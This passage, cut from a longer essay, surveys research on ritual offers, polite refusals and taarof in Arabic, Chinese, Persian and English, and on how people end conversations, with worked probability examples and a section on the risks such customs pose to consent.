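4. Najwa asks her to have another spoonful, and Amal takes it at once.
5. Najwa offers still more nuts. Amal refuses and repeats her thanks.
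6. Najwa asks her to have one more "and make me feel good". Amal swears to God that she doesn't want any more, and Najwa says, "Just as you like."

Amal's nuts served the same purpose as the small bite at a Chinese dinner, but they didn't settle the matter immediately. Najwa used them to get Amal to take one more spoonful. They also helped make Amal's final refusal believable. By then she had let Najwa insist, eaten something and given a reason, so Najwa could believe her and stop without seeming stingy. Grainger and colleagues list accepting something small, giving an excuse and promising to accept another time among the usual ways to support a genuine refusal.

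Najwa's plea to "make me feel good" makes accepting the nuts a favour to her. In their analysis, an Arab host has a right as well as a duty to be generous, and the guest is obliged to give the host that chance. They add that because everyone expects an offer and a first refusal, a single offer may look like an empty formality, so hosts have to insist to seem sincere. They quote Al-Khatib's earlier study of Jordan, in which someone who invites without insisting seems not to mean it and someone who accepts without reluctance seems gluttonous. Under such a custom, neither person can safely skip the first round, even when both know what they want.

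In the other Libyan example, a man named Abdulaziz arrives at a relative's house just as the family is about to eat. The host tells him that his horse is fast, an idiom for arriving in time for a meal. Abdulaziz puts his hand on his heart to refuse, busies himself with the children, and says he has already eaten. The host then says "in the name of God", the words people say to begin a meal, which ends the contest. Like the diner who pays the bill on the way back from the restroom, the host acts as if the matter were already settled. The host is also ten years older than Abdulaziz, which makes it easier for him to insist.

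The two British exchanges in the study are shorter. In one, a neighbour drops off a passport form, declines to come in, declines a cup of tea because he has to collect his children from school, and leaves on good terms. In the other, a friend who has been drinking cocktails in a garden turns down another Pimm's. The hostess offers pitta bread and hummus instead, the friend mentions a half-made lasagne at home, and the hostess laughs and lets her go. In both cases the host makes two offers, the second a little different from the first, and accepts the second refusal. Grainger and colleagues suggest that insisting more than once would intrude on the guest's freedom.

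The researchers compared four conversations. They had recordings of the Libyan ones but wrote down the British ones from memory. People who reconstruct a conversation may leave out repetitions, so the real British exchanges could have been longer. The researchers don't claim to have measured a difference between two cultures, and they stress that the same moves occur in both languages.

They began the study after a misunderstanding at a café. Sara Mills asked her colleagues whether they wanted coffee. Karen Grainger, the only other English member of the group, said yes, and all the Arabic speakers said no. They were waiting for a second offer, which they would have accepted, but Mills took their first answer as final and they went without coffee. In Zheng Xuan's terms, they had declined for the sake of ritual and she had heard a final refusal. A fixed count of refusals works only between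 people who both know it.

A foreign guest in China may mean a refusal, and the host may still keep offering. In *Offering food and alcohol in Chinese and English*, House, Kádár and Xia (2025) examine why Chinese ways of offering food and drink often irritate foreign residents. They collected the experiences of English-speaking foreigners in China and then compared the conventions of the two languages. They describe offering as a ritual duty of the host, almost a sacred one. On this view, a guest who refuses more and more bluntly is trying to stop the host from doing that duty. Taking a small bite would probably work better, but only a guest who knows the ritual would think of it.

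### How a convention can fade

Pressing food on a guest makes more sense when food is scarce. When meat is a luxury, a polite guest will hold back, and the host has to insist to make sure the guest gets enough. When everybody has plenty to eat at home, a third helping is worth less to the guest and may even be unwelcome, so insisting is no longer obviously kind.

A custom of insisting can also fade for reasons that have little to do with food, as may have happened in England. Grainger and colleagues cite a historical study by Qu, who argues that English hosts also used to press hospitality on their guests, and that this began to change in the 17th century. As people distinguished more sharply between private homes and public places such as coffee houses, guests found it harder to enter a home without a specific invitation. Grainger and colleagues also cite other historians who connect the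 new manners with the growth of towns and a middle class, and later with a stronger idea of the independent individual. If Qu is right, the reserve of the two British hostesses is a fairly recent habit among the English.

People offer and refuse according to what they expect the other person to do, so the habit is fragile once enough people drop it. When most hosts stop repeating their offers, guests who refuse out of politeness risk going without, and those who are still hungry learn to accept the first time. Hosts can then assume that a "no" is sincere, which gives them less reason to ask again. This change is awkward for guests who learned the older manners, because they may decline once out of habit and not be asked again.

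## Telling a polite refusal from a real one

A guest who says no to a second helping may use the same words whether they are full or only being polite, so the host has to decide whether to ask again. Linguists call an offer or a refusal *ostensible* if the speaker makes it for politeness, doesn't mean it literally and expects the other person to see this. The ritual refusals in the *Yili* are an example, and they aren't lies, because they deceive nobody who knows the custom.

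### Invitations that nobody expects to be accepted

The term comes from *Ostensible Invitations*, a 1990 paper by the Stanford psychologists Isaacs and Clark. In one example, Ross and Cathy were dating and had planned to study together on a Friday evening. Ross phoned to cancel because friends had arrived early for a football game in Berkeley and he wanted to join them that night. He explained the plan and asked, "Do you want to come?" Cathy said she would pass. Both later told the researchers that Ross hadn't meant her to accept and that she had known this.

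Isaacs and Clark use the exchange to illustrate five properties that define an ostensible invitation. Ross pretends to invite Cathy sincerely (pretense), and both of them know that he is pretending and that the other knows it (mutual recognition). Cathy plays along by answering as if he had meant it (collusion). If she had asked whether he really meant it, he could not honestly have said either yes or no (ambivalence). His main purpose goes unstated (off-record purpose). Ambivalence separates such invitations from sarcasm and teasing. A sarcastic speaker will readily admit to not meaning it, but Ross could not honestly do so because he would have liked Cathy's company on a different evening.

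A sincere invitation normally leads the hearer to believe that the speaker wants her there, and also to feel that he likes her. In this situation Cathy couldn't believe that Ross wanted her there, but she could still feel that he liked her, since he had taken at least a small risk that she would say yes. If he had explained this outright, Cathy would have had to respond, and denying that she was offended would have implied that she had some reason to be. Insincere invitations can also hurt people. Another student, Sharon, invited her boyfriend's shy roommate to dinner mostly to tease him, when both of them knew that he wouldn't want to come.

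Ostensible invitations are rare in ordinary American conversation and hard to stage in a laboratory, so Isaacs and Clark took most of their 156 examples from other people's reports. Fifty-two students in a psycholinguistics class each wrote down one sincere and one insincere invitation or offer that they had witnessed. Ten undergraduates recalled four each in interviews. Both friends in each of ten pairs separately described an occasion when one had made an ostensible invitation to the other. The last two examples came from Isaacs's own recorded phone calls. The class and the interviews supplied 72 sincere and 72 insincere examples, and the two kinds differed in seven ways.

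| Cue | Insincere | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| The guest obviously can't or won't come, or the inviter can't provide what is on offer | 44% | 7% |
| The guest prompted the invitation | 75% | 19% |
| The inviter gives no reason to come beyond courtesy | 82% | 47% |
| The inviter doesn't ask again after the guest hesitates or declines | 82% | 26% |
| The inviter leaves necessary arrangements vague | 69% | 8% |
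| The inviter hedges ("well", "I guess", "if you want") | 54% | 19% |
| The inviter pauses, mumbles, looks away or sounds wrong | 47% | 1% |

(The two insincere figures for hedging and delivery follow the counts in the paper's appendix. Its text gives 42% and 61%.)

Because the students reconstructed these conversations from memory, they may have reported how an insincere invitation ought to sound. Someone who has already decided that an invitation was empty can easily remember an "um" that nobody said. Link and Kreuz (2005), in *The comprehension of ostensible speech acts*, tested whether people recognise the cues by giving them written conversations to judge. Readers saw the defining properties in ostensible exchanges but not in sincere ones, and they used the cues to tell the two apart, although the experiment can't show how often speakers produce those cues. Hedging is probably one of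 the weaker cues. Drew (2018), in *Equivocal invitations (in English)*, examined invitations in British and American telephone calls and found that people who want company also tend to invite cautiously.

### Where hosts insist either way

For a deference loop, the most important of these cues is whether the inviter asks again. In Isaacs and Clark's examples, after a guest hesitated or declined, inviters repeated 17 of 23 genuine invitations but only 7 of 39 insincere ones. If both kinds were equally common, a repeated invitation would be genuine about 80% of the time.

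This cue is much less useful in Iran. *Invitations in Persian and English* (Eslami, 2005) compares genuine and ostensible invitations. Some of the English cues also occur in Persian, but Eslami found that they aren't enough to tell the two kinds apart. Persian speakers also often make ostensible invitations as part of taarof. According to CARLA's *Invitations*, a teaching page that draws on this work, people expect an inviter to repeat any invitation several times, sincere or not.

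For *A Comparative Study of Ostensible Invitations in English and Persian*, Dastpak and Mollaei (2011) collected Persian examples, mostly from students, and compared them with Isaacs and Clark's published counts. After a hesitation or refusal, Persian inviters repeated 72 of 84 genuine invitations and 52 of 74 ostensible ones. If both kinds were equally common, a repeated Persian invitation would be genuine only about 55% of the time. Some percentages in the paper contradict its own counts, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the direction agrees with Eslami's account.

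Persian refusals are also hard to read. Babai Shishavan (2016), in *Refusals of invitations and offers in Persian*, found that Isaacs and Clark's cues appear in ritual refusals but don't always separate them from genuine ones. In one example, a couple without a car are leaving a friend's home at half past midnight, when the buses have stopped and they live half an hour away on foot. The friend offers them a lift, and the woman replies that they don't want to trouble him and would like to walk a little. He says the drive will take no more than five minutes, so she thanks him and they all go to the car. Someone who really wanted to walk could have used the same words, so the late hour, the distance and how tired the couple looked were better evidence that she was only being polite.

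### A quick no and a slow one

Mandarin speakers seem to give clearer signals. In *Yes or no*, Su (2020) had 22 native speakers each act out 12 scenes of everyday hospitality with one of five other native speakers, for a total of 264 conversations. The person making the offer or invitation was either a professor or a friend. Some scenes specified whether the recipient should finally accept, and others left it open.

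The conversations followed four patterns: speakers accepted at once (single-cycle acceptance), refused only once and did not go on to accept (single-cycle refusal), refused before accepting (refusal-before-acceptance), or refused in more than one round (multi-cycle refusal). Su counted 110 genuine refusals and 61 ostensible ones, and the two kinds sounded different.

Genuine refusals often came after a delay. Speakers softened them and gave a specific outside cause. Ostensible refusals were usually immediate, short and blunt. In some, speakers focused on the other person, saying for example that the host was taking too much trouble or that there was no need to repay a favour. In others, they mentioned a personal feeling or gave a vague reason. Suppose a host asks two guests to stay for dinner. One says at once, "No, no, it's too much trouble!" The other pauses and says, "I'd have loved to,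 but my train leaves at seven." The host can probably persuade the first guest but not the second.

A ritual refusal can be blunter than a real one, though an English speaker might expect the opposite. A real refusal disappoints the host, so the guest has a reason to soften it, while a ritual refusal disappoints nobody because both people expect another offer. A ritual refusal also has to let the guest accept later, so "I don't want to trouble you" works better than "I have a train to catch." The host can reply that it's no trouble, but a guest who mentions a train and then stays has to explain why the train no longer matters. Foreigners in China who refuse food more and more bluntly may keep being offered it partly because their quick, flat "no" resembles a ritual refusal.

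Fang and Zhao (2026), in *A closer look at explanations in refusals*, asked 100 Chinese university students what they would say in various situations. The students mostly blamed their refusals on things they could not control, which made them seem less responsible for disappointing the other person. But a guest can invent a train to catch, so an excuse doesn't prove that the refusal is real. A host who doubts the excuse can try to remove the obstacle, as Najwa did when she suggested that Amal take a day off from her diet.

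How often speakers in *Yes or no* refused out of politeness depended on the combination of the type of offer, the reason for it and the difference in rank. A straightforward invitation or offer from a professor drew few such refusals, which recalls the rule in the *Book of Rites* that a youth should not presume to decline an elder's gift. When a friend wanted to repay a favour, speakers more often refused before accepting or refused repeatedly. This makes sense because the first "no" lets the speaker tell the friend that the favour needed no repayment. However, the speakers were role-playing, so they did not risk losing a real offer by refusing.

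People also refuse requests and suggestions that they intend to accept, though researchers have rarely studied this. In *Ostensible Refusals in Mandarin Chinese*, Zhang (2024) found that speakers do this as well as refusing invitations and offers they want. For example, a party guest who wants to sing may say "I'm terrible" when first asked, then get up when asked again. Zhang found that speakers rely on tone of voice and other non-verbal signals as well as wording, so transcripts and text messages omit some of the evidence.

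Learners have to pick up these signals over time. *Refusing invitations and offers in second language Chinese* (Su, 2022) compared 54 American learners at three levels with 22 native speakers. Learners at every level had much the same range of ways to refuse, but the more advanced ones combined them more like native speakers did in a given situation. Native speakers consistently considered the hearer when refusing, but the study could not establish at what stage learners begin to do the same.

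### What a host can learn by asking again

A host who can't read the cues can still learn something by repeating the offer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70% of first refusals are ritual. If the host offers again, a guest whose refusal was ritual declines 30% of the time, and a guest who meant it declines 95% of the time.

Suppose 1,000 guests refuse a first offer, 700 out of politeness and 300 because they mean it. When the host offers again, 30% of the polite guests (210) and 95% of the sincere ones (285) decline. The chance that a second refusal is merely polite is 210/495, or about 42%. If the same proportions decline a third offer, 63 polite guests and about 271 sincere ones remain, and the chance falls to about 19%. Each further refusal multiplies the odds that the guest is only being polite by 0.30/0.95, or a little under a third.

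Each time the host repeats the offer, a few guests who meant their refusal give in. On the second offer, 490 guests who had refused out of politeness accept, and so do 15 who would rather not. Unwilling guests make up a larger share of those who accept with each further offer.

| Refusals so far | Chance that the latest one is ritual | Share of those accepting the next offer who don't want it |
|---|---|---|
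| 1 | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 42% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 23% |

As the host keeps insisting, a "no" becomes more believable and a "yes" less so. The calculation assumes that guests are equally likely to give in each time the host insists. If real guests tire of refusing, their later acceptances are even weaker evidence that they want what is offered.

When a host should stop offering food depends on how bad each mistake would be. If pressing an unwilling guest is as bad as leaving a willing one without food, the host should ask again only while the refusal is more likely than not to be ritual, which means asking again after the first refusal and stopping at the second. If leaving a willing guest without food is three times as bad, the host should continue until the chance that the refusal is ritual falls below 25%, which happens at the third refusal. A short fixed count, such as Zheng Xuan's rule that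 a third refusal is final, can therefore work about as well as judging each guest carefully.

Refusals are also easier to interpret when everyone knows how many it takes to end the offers. Once guests know that the host will stop at the second refusal, those who want to eat will accept the second offer, and almost every second refusal will be real. But a number that suits one place may not suit another. If only 10% of first refusals were ritual, the chance that a second refusal was ritual would be about 3%, and a host who kept asking would mostly be bothering people.

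### Who pays for a mistake

When a host overrides a real refusal, the guest suffers most of the harm. The guest may eat until it hurts, or have a drink and then be unable to drive home. When a host drops an offer that the guest wanted, the guest goes without, like the Arabic speakers who missed their coffee. The host loses a chance to be generous and may seem stingy.

Hosts may not find out that they pressed food on a guest who had eaten enough, because the guest praises the cooking anyway. They also may not find out that they left a guest hungry by taking a polite refusal as real, since the guest can hardly complain about not getting what they turned down. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't settle the question, because a guest who is refusing out of politeness will hear it as another offer. Leaving the food within reach works better, since the guest can take some without having to answer.

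A guest who takes an empty offer literally puts the host in an awkward position. CARLA explains that in China, "Please stay for dinner" is often a conventional way of ending a visit. The visitor usually declines and leaves, and a foreigner who accepts may find that there is no dinner.

### The danger to consent

A custom in which "no" can mean "ask me again" gives people an excuse to ignore refusals. This matters little when someone is offering cake, but a great deal when the refusal concerns sex or medical treatment. People can mistake a real refusal for modesty, or pretend that they did.

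Defenders of the custom can reply that it protects real refusals among people who share it. On this view, a guest who means the refusal can show it in a recognised way, such as a specific reason, a third refusal or an oath like Amal's, and a host who keeps insisting after that is breaking the custom.

That is a good reply for two friends who grew up with the same rules and are arguing over food. It is much weaker when people learned different rules, or when one has power over the other, since a junior employee may not dare to refuse the boss three times. A frightened person's quick, flat "no" can also be mistaken for politeness, because Su found that form mainly in refusals that speakers didn't mean.

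Asking again requires more confidence when the stakes are higher. If pressing an unwilling person is ten times as bad as dropping a welcome offer, asking again makes sense only when the refusal is more than 91% likely to have been ritual. A 70% chance would not justify it. A "yes" obtained by insisting would also be poor evidence of consent, since some people who say it have merely given in.

One could limit the custom to things that benefit the person refusing, such as food and gifts, and treat every refusal of a request as final. Zhang's findings suggest that some refusals of requests are only polite, so this rule would sometimes lead to mistakes. But a mistake would do little harm in cases like the party, where a guest who wanted to sing can still say so.

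## Taarof in Iran

*Taarof* is the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people humble themselves, elevate the other person, offer, refuse and insist. The word comes from Arabic, where it means becoming acquainted. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Taʿārof*, it covers everything from letting someone go through a door first to making the largest offer of hospitality the speaker can think of. Refusing hospitality is also taarof. Jewish, Christian and Zoroastrian Iranians practise it as well as Muslims, and Kurds, Baluchis and Azeri Turks do so in their own languages.

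### A vocabulary for lowering oneself

Persian speakers can choose between several verbs for the same action, depending on whose action it is. The anthropologist William Beeman described the system in *Language, Status, and Power in Iran* (1986).

| Meaning | Neutral verb | For the speaker's own action | For the other person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give | *dadan* | *taqdim kardan*, "to offer" | *lotf kardan*, "to do a favour" |
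| Say | *goftan* | *arz kardan*, "to petition" | *farmudan*, "to command" |
| Come | *amadan* | *khedmat residan*, "to arrive in service" | *tashrif avardan*, "to bring one's presence" |

Someone who misses a remark can ask what the other person "commanded", and the answer begins "I petitioned that". Both verbs mean "said". Speakers can also call themselves "slave" instead of "I", and call the other person "excellency" instead of "you". On a popular television show, a villager got this wrong when trying to ask a widow respectfully how long ago her husband had died. The villager used a form of *farmudan* ("to command"), which suits only voluntary actions, so the question sounded as if the husband had ordered his own death.

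With these words, two equals can each speak as the other's inferior and remain equals. In the doorway game, Anna and Ben get nothing if both yield, but in conversation they could both yield at once without either being left outside.

Iranians also say *befarma'id* when they point to a chair, hold out a glass of tea or let someone pass through a door. The word is an imperative of *farmudan*, "to command". The guest can return the invitation with a phrase such as "I beg you", or can accept it by saying "with your permission" and sitting down. Ben could have used the second reply at the office door, deferring to Anna by asking her permission to go first.

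### A purchase in the Tehran bazaar

Iranian shopkeepers and taxi drivers often refuse payment with the phrase *qabeli nadare*, roughly "it isn't worthy of you", but they don't mean it literally. In *Offers and expressions of thanks as face enhancing acts*, Koutlaki (2002) analysed a taped sale from Tehran's Central Bazaar. Jafar, who also has a shop there, has brought a friend and the friend's wife to an acquaintance's shop, and they have chosen what they want.

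1. Jafar asks the shopkeeper to tell them their "fine", meaning the price. This spares the shopkeeper from having to raise the subject of money.
2. The shopkeeper says it's nothing. He risks very little, because everyone present knows that he expects to be paid.
3. Jafar thanks him. An English speaker might think that Jafar has just accepted free goods, but his thanks work as a refusal. They acknowledge the honour and leave the bill open.
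4. The shopkeeper twice tells "dear Jafar" to leave it. Jafar and his friend both thank him again.
5. The shopkeeper swears by God that he means it, "without taarof".
6. Jafar replies that it is as if the shop were their own. In Koutlaki's reading, he is encouraging the shopkeeper to name a price, perhaps with a good discount.
7. The shopkeeper refuses twice more. Then he adds up the prices, lowering all of them as he goes, and asks for 1,500 tomans.
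8. The friend hands over the money. The shopkeeper says that the goods are worth nothing, and then swears by his own soul. That makes eight refusals.
9. The shopkeeper tries to return some of the money, and Jafar insists that he keep it. The shopkeeper pushes part of it into Jafar's hand, Jafar takes it, and they exchange thanks and blessings.

Koutlaki would expect fewer refusals in a sale between strangers. This shopkeeper knew Jafar, who had just brought him a customer. Taking the money too easily would have suggested that he saw Jafar only as a source of profit. Refusing so often also honoured Jafar in front of his friend.

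Nobody doubted that the customers would pay, but the ritual got them a discount and some of their money back. Like the small bite at a Chinese dinner, the returned money let each side give in a little, the customers by paying and the shopkeeper by giving them something.

### Getting the lower hand

Beeman defined taarof as "the active, ritualized realization of differential status in interaction". In his account, people's rank depends on who else is present, and they work it out partly through the words they choose. The most common strategy, which he called "getting the lower hand", is to claim the lower position and assign the higher one to the other person.

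People compete for the lower position because the higher one carries duties. A superior is supposed to be generous, so someone who has just accepted the higher position will find it harder to refuse a small request. Visitors can use this by making the trip and greeting first, which lowers them and obliges the host to treat them kindly as guests. Beeman reports that Iranian officials often protected themselves from such requests by refusing to see people. One of his informants preferred to say "we" when praising a man, because "I" would make the man suspect him of wanting a favour.

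The strategy fails if the person whose status is being raised sees through it or thinks the speaker has no right to use it. Beeman was once waiting in the office of the governor general of Fars Province when a server came round with tea and had one glass left over. A minor official motioned for the server to give it to a villager standing in a corner. The villager, who had business with the official, began a flattering protest. The official lost patience, asked the villager whether he was really doing taarof over a glass of tea, and demanded to know who he thought he was. Beeman explains that the villager was acting like a guest when he had no standing to be one. He should have silently waved the server away and looked in the other direction.

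Beeman based the book on his recordings of ordinary talk, including greetings, village gossip, and conversations at weddings, at dinners and at work. He also asked Iranians how they interpreted it. This is good evidence of which words go with which ranks, but weaker evidence of motives, since a recording shows that a man lowered himself but seldom whether he hoped to gain something by it. Beeman wrote that in most interactions people aim to keep their relationships as they are, and that his informants also saw genuine concern for the other person in these contests.

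### Offers that honour both people

Brown and Levinson classed offers and thanks as threats to face, but Koutlaki argued that both enhance face among Iranian friends, relatives and acquaintances.

Persian speakers describe face with two words. *Shakhsiat* is a person's character and social standing, which people judge largely from manners and upbringing. *Ehteram* is respect shown to another person. Someone who shows *ehteram* raises the other person and displays their own *shakhsiat*, so an offer honours both people. A refusal does too, because it shows concern for the other person's trouble or expense. Koutlaki agrees that Iranians are sensitive to debts, but says they regard owing each other favours as a normal part of life, not a burden.

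One man told Koutlaki that his wife's unmarried aunt offered him a bed for the night whenever he visited. Both he and the aunt knew he had to refuse. Koutlaki regards the offer as sincere in one sense, because the aunt was expressing real affection even though she wasn't really offering a bed.

Koutlaki drew on recordings of about 60 people at dinners, on New Year visits and in shops, and on informal interviews with 20 individuals and 10 students. Many of the speakers were her husband's relatives and friends, who had known her for years and probably talked much as usual. But people who already like each other are the most likely to take an offer as a sign of warmth. Koutlaki limits her conclusion to such relationships, and she analyses a handful of conversations without counting how often each pattern occurs.

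Her account and Beeman's can both be true of the bazaar. The shopkeeper honoured Jafar and also had something to gain. One of Koutlaki's informants said that shopkeepers refuse payment so that customers will come back even if the prices are slightly higher than elsewhere.

The glass of tea is harder to explain with Koutlaki's account. If raising someone simply enhanced his face, the official should have been pleased, but he was annoyed, apparently because the flattery came with a claim on him that he didn't want to grant. Friends and relatives already have such claims on each other, so they have less reason to mind. This may be why Koutlaki's speakers enjoyed the kind of exchange that Beeman's official resented.

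### How Iranians bring it to an end

Age or rank often decides who goes through a door first. *Taarof in Iranian speech etiquette* (Ahmadi Beni, 2022) describes how a younger person invites an older one to go first, and the older one bows slightly and enters. A boss goes ahead of an employee. Age also decides between a man and a woman, although some Iranians now say "ladies first", so the two rules conflict when the man is older.

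A person of lower rank can also avoid the contest altogether. Beeman describes servants and junior office workers who walked several paces behind a superior so that they would never reach a doorway together. A hostess who carries round a tray of sweets has her hands full, so nobody can press her to take one first. Beeman called complete withdrawal a "trump card". If someone folds his hands and looks at the floor, the other person has nothing to argue with and has to go first, sometimes rather angrily. This would have worked for Anna, because Ben could not have offered the door back to someone who had stopped taking part.

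Custom also limits the number of rounds, but less exactly than Zheng Xuan's three grades do. Koutlaki reports that people should refuse an offer at least once, and often more than once. Beeman writes that a host who means an invitation will repeat it up to three times after the first refusal. Ahmadi Beni's examples include three invitations and three refusals when a guest leaves, but only two of each when two men meet in the street. The number can rise when people have more to prove to each other, as in the bazaar example with eight refusals.

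When talking doesn't settle a taarof exchange, people use their hands. Jafar, the customer in the bazaar, put the money in front of the shopkeeper, who pushed some of it back into his hand. A host can also physically delay someone's departure. *Iranian Ritual Politeness System* (Izadi, 2020) analyses a recording of two close friends, Ali and Reza, outside Ali's house at eleven at night. Reza has driven Ali home, and Ali invites him in.

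Reza declines twice, the second time saying he has something to do. Ali asks him to come in for just a minute. Reza thanks him and asks whether Ali needs anything from him, a usual way to begin a goodbye, then holds out his hand. Ali won't shake it and asks, "Are you doing taarof?" Reza swears by God that he isn't and sends his greetings to the family. Ali then offers his own hand and says he is at Reza's service, Reza calls himself Ali's slave, and they part.

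Ali didn't expect Reza to come in. His family wasn't ready for a visitor, and the women of the house would have had to cover their hair or leave the room. But Reza had given him a lift, so Ali owed him an invitation, and insisting made it warmer. Izadi concludes that taarof both connects people and marks the distance between them. Ali's invitation showed friendship, but he might have meant it if the two men had been even closer or the hour earlier.

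### "I'm not doing taarof"

Ali's question was part of the ritual, even though it looks like a way to step outside it and find out what Reza wants. Koutlaki remarks that telling a guest not to do taarof is just another way of doing it. In one of her recordings, a hostess offers fruit to a guest who is trying to leave, and asks whether he is doing taarof. He says of course not, he has a sore throat. She answers that her bananas and apples won't hurt his throat, then offers milk and tea.

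Saying that an offer isn't taarof is hard to believe because people who are only being polite have as much reason to say it as people who are sincere. A host who is only being polite has to act as if he means the invitation, and saying that it isn't taarof is part of doing so. If everyone believed the statement, polite hosts would use it to make their offers sound warmer, and people would soon stop believing it. The shopkeeper in the bazaar swore that he was speaking "without taarof" about goods that he then sold.

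Suppose, with invented numbers, that a refusal is equally likely to be sincere or merely polite. If 90% of people who mean their refusal would deny doing taarof, and 60% of those who are only being polite would also deny it, a denial raises the chance that the refusal is sincere from 50% to only 60%, which leaves the host still quite unsure.

Iranians also swear oaths that neither side takes literally, although an oath should be stronger because a religious person may hesitate to swear falsely. Koutlaki recorded a man in London repaying cash that a friend had lent him two days earlier for a second-hand car. They had agreed on the date of repayment, but the lender swore by God that he didn't want the money. The borrower swore too, and told him that he was like a brother. The lender eventually took the cash, counted it and found too much, because the borrower had added money for a dinner that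 the lender had paid for. They argued again, with more oaths, until the lender accepted half of the extra amount.

Reza's oath persuaded Ali, but the lender's didn't persuade the borrower, although both swore by God. The circumstances supported Reza's oath, since it was late, he had a reason to leave, and Ali's house was not prepared for guests. But the lender was owed the money, and he and the borrower had both expected him to take it. People seem to rely more on the circumstances than on the oath itself to judge whether the speaker means it.

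People also watch what the other person does. When a guest puts on his coat or holds out his hand, staying becomes more awkward by the second, which doesn't happen if he only says he must go. Hosts can show that an invitation is sincere by making it in advance. Beeman explains that an employer would attend the wedding of a servant's child if the servant invited him properly beforehand, while an offhand invitation at the door is usually a way to end a conversation.

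### Too much, too little and taken literally

Iranians criticise each other for doing too little taarof, and also for doing too much. A host who offers only once has done a "dry and empty" taarof, which suggests a lack of warmth. One person Koutlaki interviewed said that guests sometimes leave the table half-hungry because nobody insisted enough for them to help themselves. Some of her other interviewees complained of hosts who wouldn't stop pressing food on them.

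People can also be too polite for the setting. Izadi's (2016) *Over-politeness in Persian professional interactions* studied two kinds of Persian academic talk and found that participants sometimes treated practices that are usually polite as excessive. The villager with the tea had a similar problem, since his protest might have been charming in someone's home.

Outsiders may not know that they are supposed to refuse. Beeman says everyone except foreigners knows not to accept doorstep invitations to tea or dinner. In a shop the mistake would be worse, because a visitor who believed the shopkeeper would walk out with goods he hadn't paid for. Misunderstandings also occur when Iranians go abroad. Izadi, in *Intercultural Politeness and Impoliteness*, studied 15 Iranian students and 10 Malaysian university teachers, and found that their different habits could make people seem rude or too polite.

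Taarof also makes it hard to talk about money. Jafar had to ask for the price and was refused six times before he heard it. Ahmadi Beni, citing other work by Izadi, reports that someone who breaks the rules of taarof may face a delay in closing a deal or receiving a payment. Following the rules can also cost money. Suppose an electrician repairs a neighbour's wiring and, when asked what he is owed, says it was nothing. He expects the neighbour to ask again. If the neighbour instead leaves a small sum on the table, the electrician can hardly object, because he named no price. Someone who starts a job for a relative without discussing wages is in the same position, and may not find out until payday that the relative had a different amount in mind.

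Many Iranians would like less taarof. Encyclopaedia Iranica describes young people who despair at how pervasive it is and practise it even while they complain. Giving it up alone is difficult, because others may blame the family of someone who ignores it. Persian speakers treat "without manners" and "without a father and mother" as nearly the same insult.

Two people can drop much of taarof if they become close enough. Beeman found that intimate friends say "let's eat" or "let's go", and that formal politeness between them would come across as a joke or a sign of displeasure. But even close friends don't always drop it when money is involved, as the two men in London didn't when they argued over repaying a loan.

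## How people end a conversation

Reza got away from Ali's house by holding out his hand and swearing an oath. Ending a conversation can also be awkward when there is no invitation to refuse. Suppose Anna meets Ben in the street and they chat for ten minutes. Anything one of them says gives the other a chance to reply. If Anna leaves first, Ben may think that she was bored. He may want to leave as much as she does, and be staying only for her sake.

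The sociologists Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, traced the difficulty of ending a conversation to the way people take turns. One person speaks at a time, and whenever someone finishes, someone else may start. These rules contain no last step, so they generate "an indefinitely extendable string of turns". The politeness rule taken from Leech also has no last step. Schegloff and Sacks were not writing about manners, however, and they distinguished their problem from that of being stuck with a bore.

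Anna can't end the conversation just by falling silent. Ben would think it was her turn to speak and look for a reason for her silence, such as anger. They need to reach, at the same moment, a point where neither is expected to speak.

### Two passes and two goodbyes

A complete closing can take as few as four turns.

1. When a topic has run out, Anna says "Okay" or "We-ell" in a falling tone, and nothing else. Schegloff and Sacks call this a possible *pre-closing*. She has taken a turn without using it to say anything new.
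2. Ben can now bring up something he hasn't had a chance to mention. If he does, the conversation resumes. If he has nothing to add, he says "Okay" too.
3. Anna says goodbye.
4. Ben says goodbye. Nobody is due to speak any more, so silence no longer counts as a missing turn.

The goodbyes are an *adjacency pair*, two linked turns by different speakers, like a question and its answer. After the first, the second is expected immediately. Anna's goodbye shows only that she wants to stop, so Ben has to reply to show that he has understood and agrees. This is why it is rude to say goodbye and hang up before the other person can answer.

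The first two turns give people a chance to raise anything they still want to discuss. Speakers often hold a subject back until it comes up naturally, which may never happen. Schegloff and Sacks mention some engineering students at Columbia University who arranged a meeting with their dean to air complaints, and then aired none. One of them explained that "the conversation never got around to that". A pre-closing gives such people a last chance, and a long conversation may follow it. In one eighty-five-page transcript, the first possible pre-closing comes on page twenty.

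Anna's "Okay" offers Ben the chance to speak, much like saying "after you" at a door. His "Okay" returns the offer. At a door this would leave them both outside, but a conversation can end this way, because it is over once neither person wants to continue. If Ben wrongly thinks Anna would like to go on talking, though, he may bring up a new topic to please her, and she may respond for the same reason.

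### A call that closes twice

One of the recordings is of a woman phoning someone called Crandall, apparently a radio host.

1. She has asked what something costs, and Crandall guesses about twenty-five dollars. She says "Oh boy" and laughs. She has her answer, so the topic is finished.
2. She says, "Okay, thank you." This adds nothing new and leaves Crandall free to speak.
3. Crandall says, "Okay dear." Both have now passed, and either could say goodbye.
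4. Instead she says "Oh by the way" and adds that she likes the new programming. "By the way" marks the remark as out of place, since people don't normally bring new matters into a closing.
5. Crandall praises her and asks her to write to a Mister Fairchild and tell him so. Her afterthought has led to a request.
6. She laughs, Crandall says "Okay?" and she says "Okay." The earlier pair of okays no longer counts, so they need another.
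7. Crandall thanks her.
8. She says "bye bye", and Crandall says it back.

A goodbye may not end the conversation. In another recording, one person said "Bye bye", and the other, after a second of silence, said "Hello?" instead of returning the goodbye. The first speaker was still there. The second admitted to having nothing in particular to say and just not feeling like hanging up.

### When people would have liked to stop

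The psychologist Adam Mastroianni was getting ready for a party when he wondered whether both people in a conversation might be secretly longing to leave. He and three colleagues published two studies of the question in 2021, which he describes in Experimental History's *Do conversations end when people want them to?*

For the first study, they surveyed 806 people online about their most recent conversation, usually with a partner, relative or friend. Mastroianni explained on the radio programme Science Friday that they asked whether people had felt ready for the conversation to end at any point. Those who said yes reported when, to the nearest minute, and the rest estimated how much longer they had wanted to talk.

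For the second, they paired 366 students and local residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and told each pair to talk for any length of time between one and 45 minutes. Everybody had to stay for the full hour, so nobody could go home early by cutting the conversation short. Afterwards the participants answered the same questions. The researchers interrupted 57 of the 183 pairs at the 45-minute limit and left them out of the main analysis, although including them made no difference to the results.

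| | Online survey | Laboratory |
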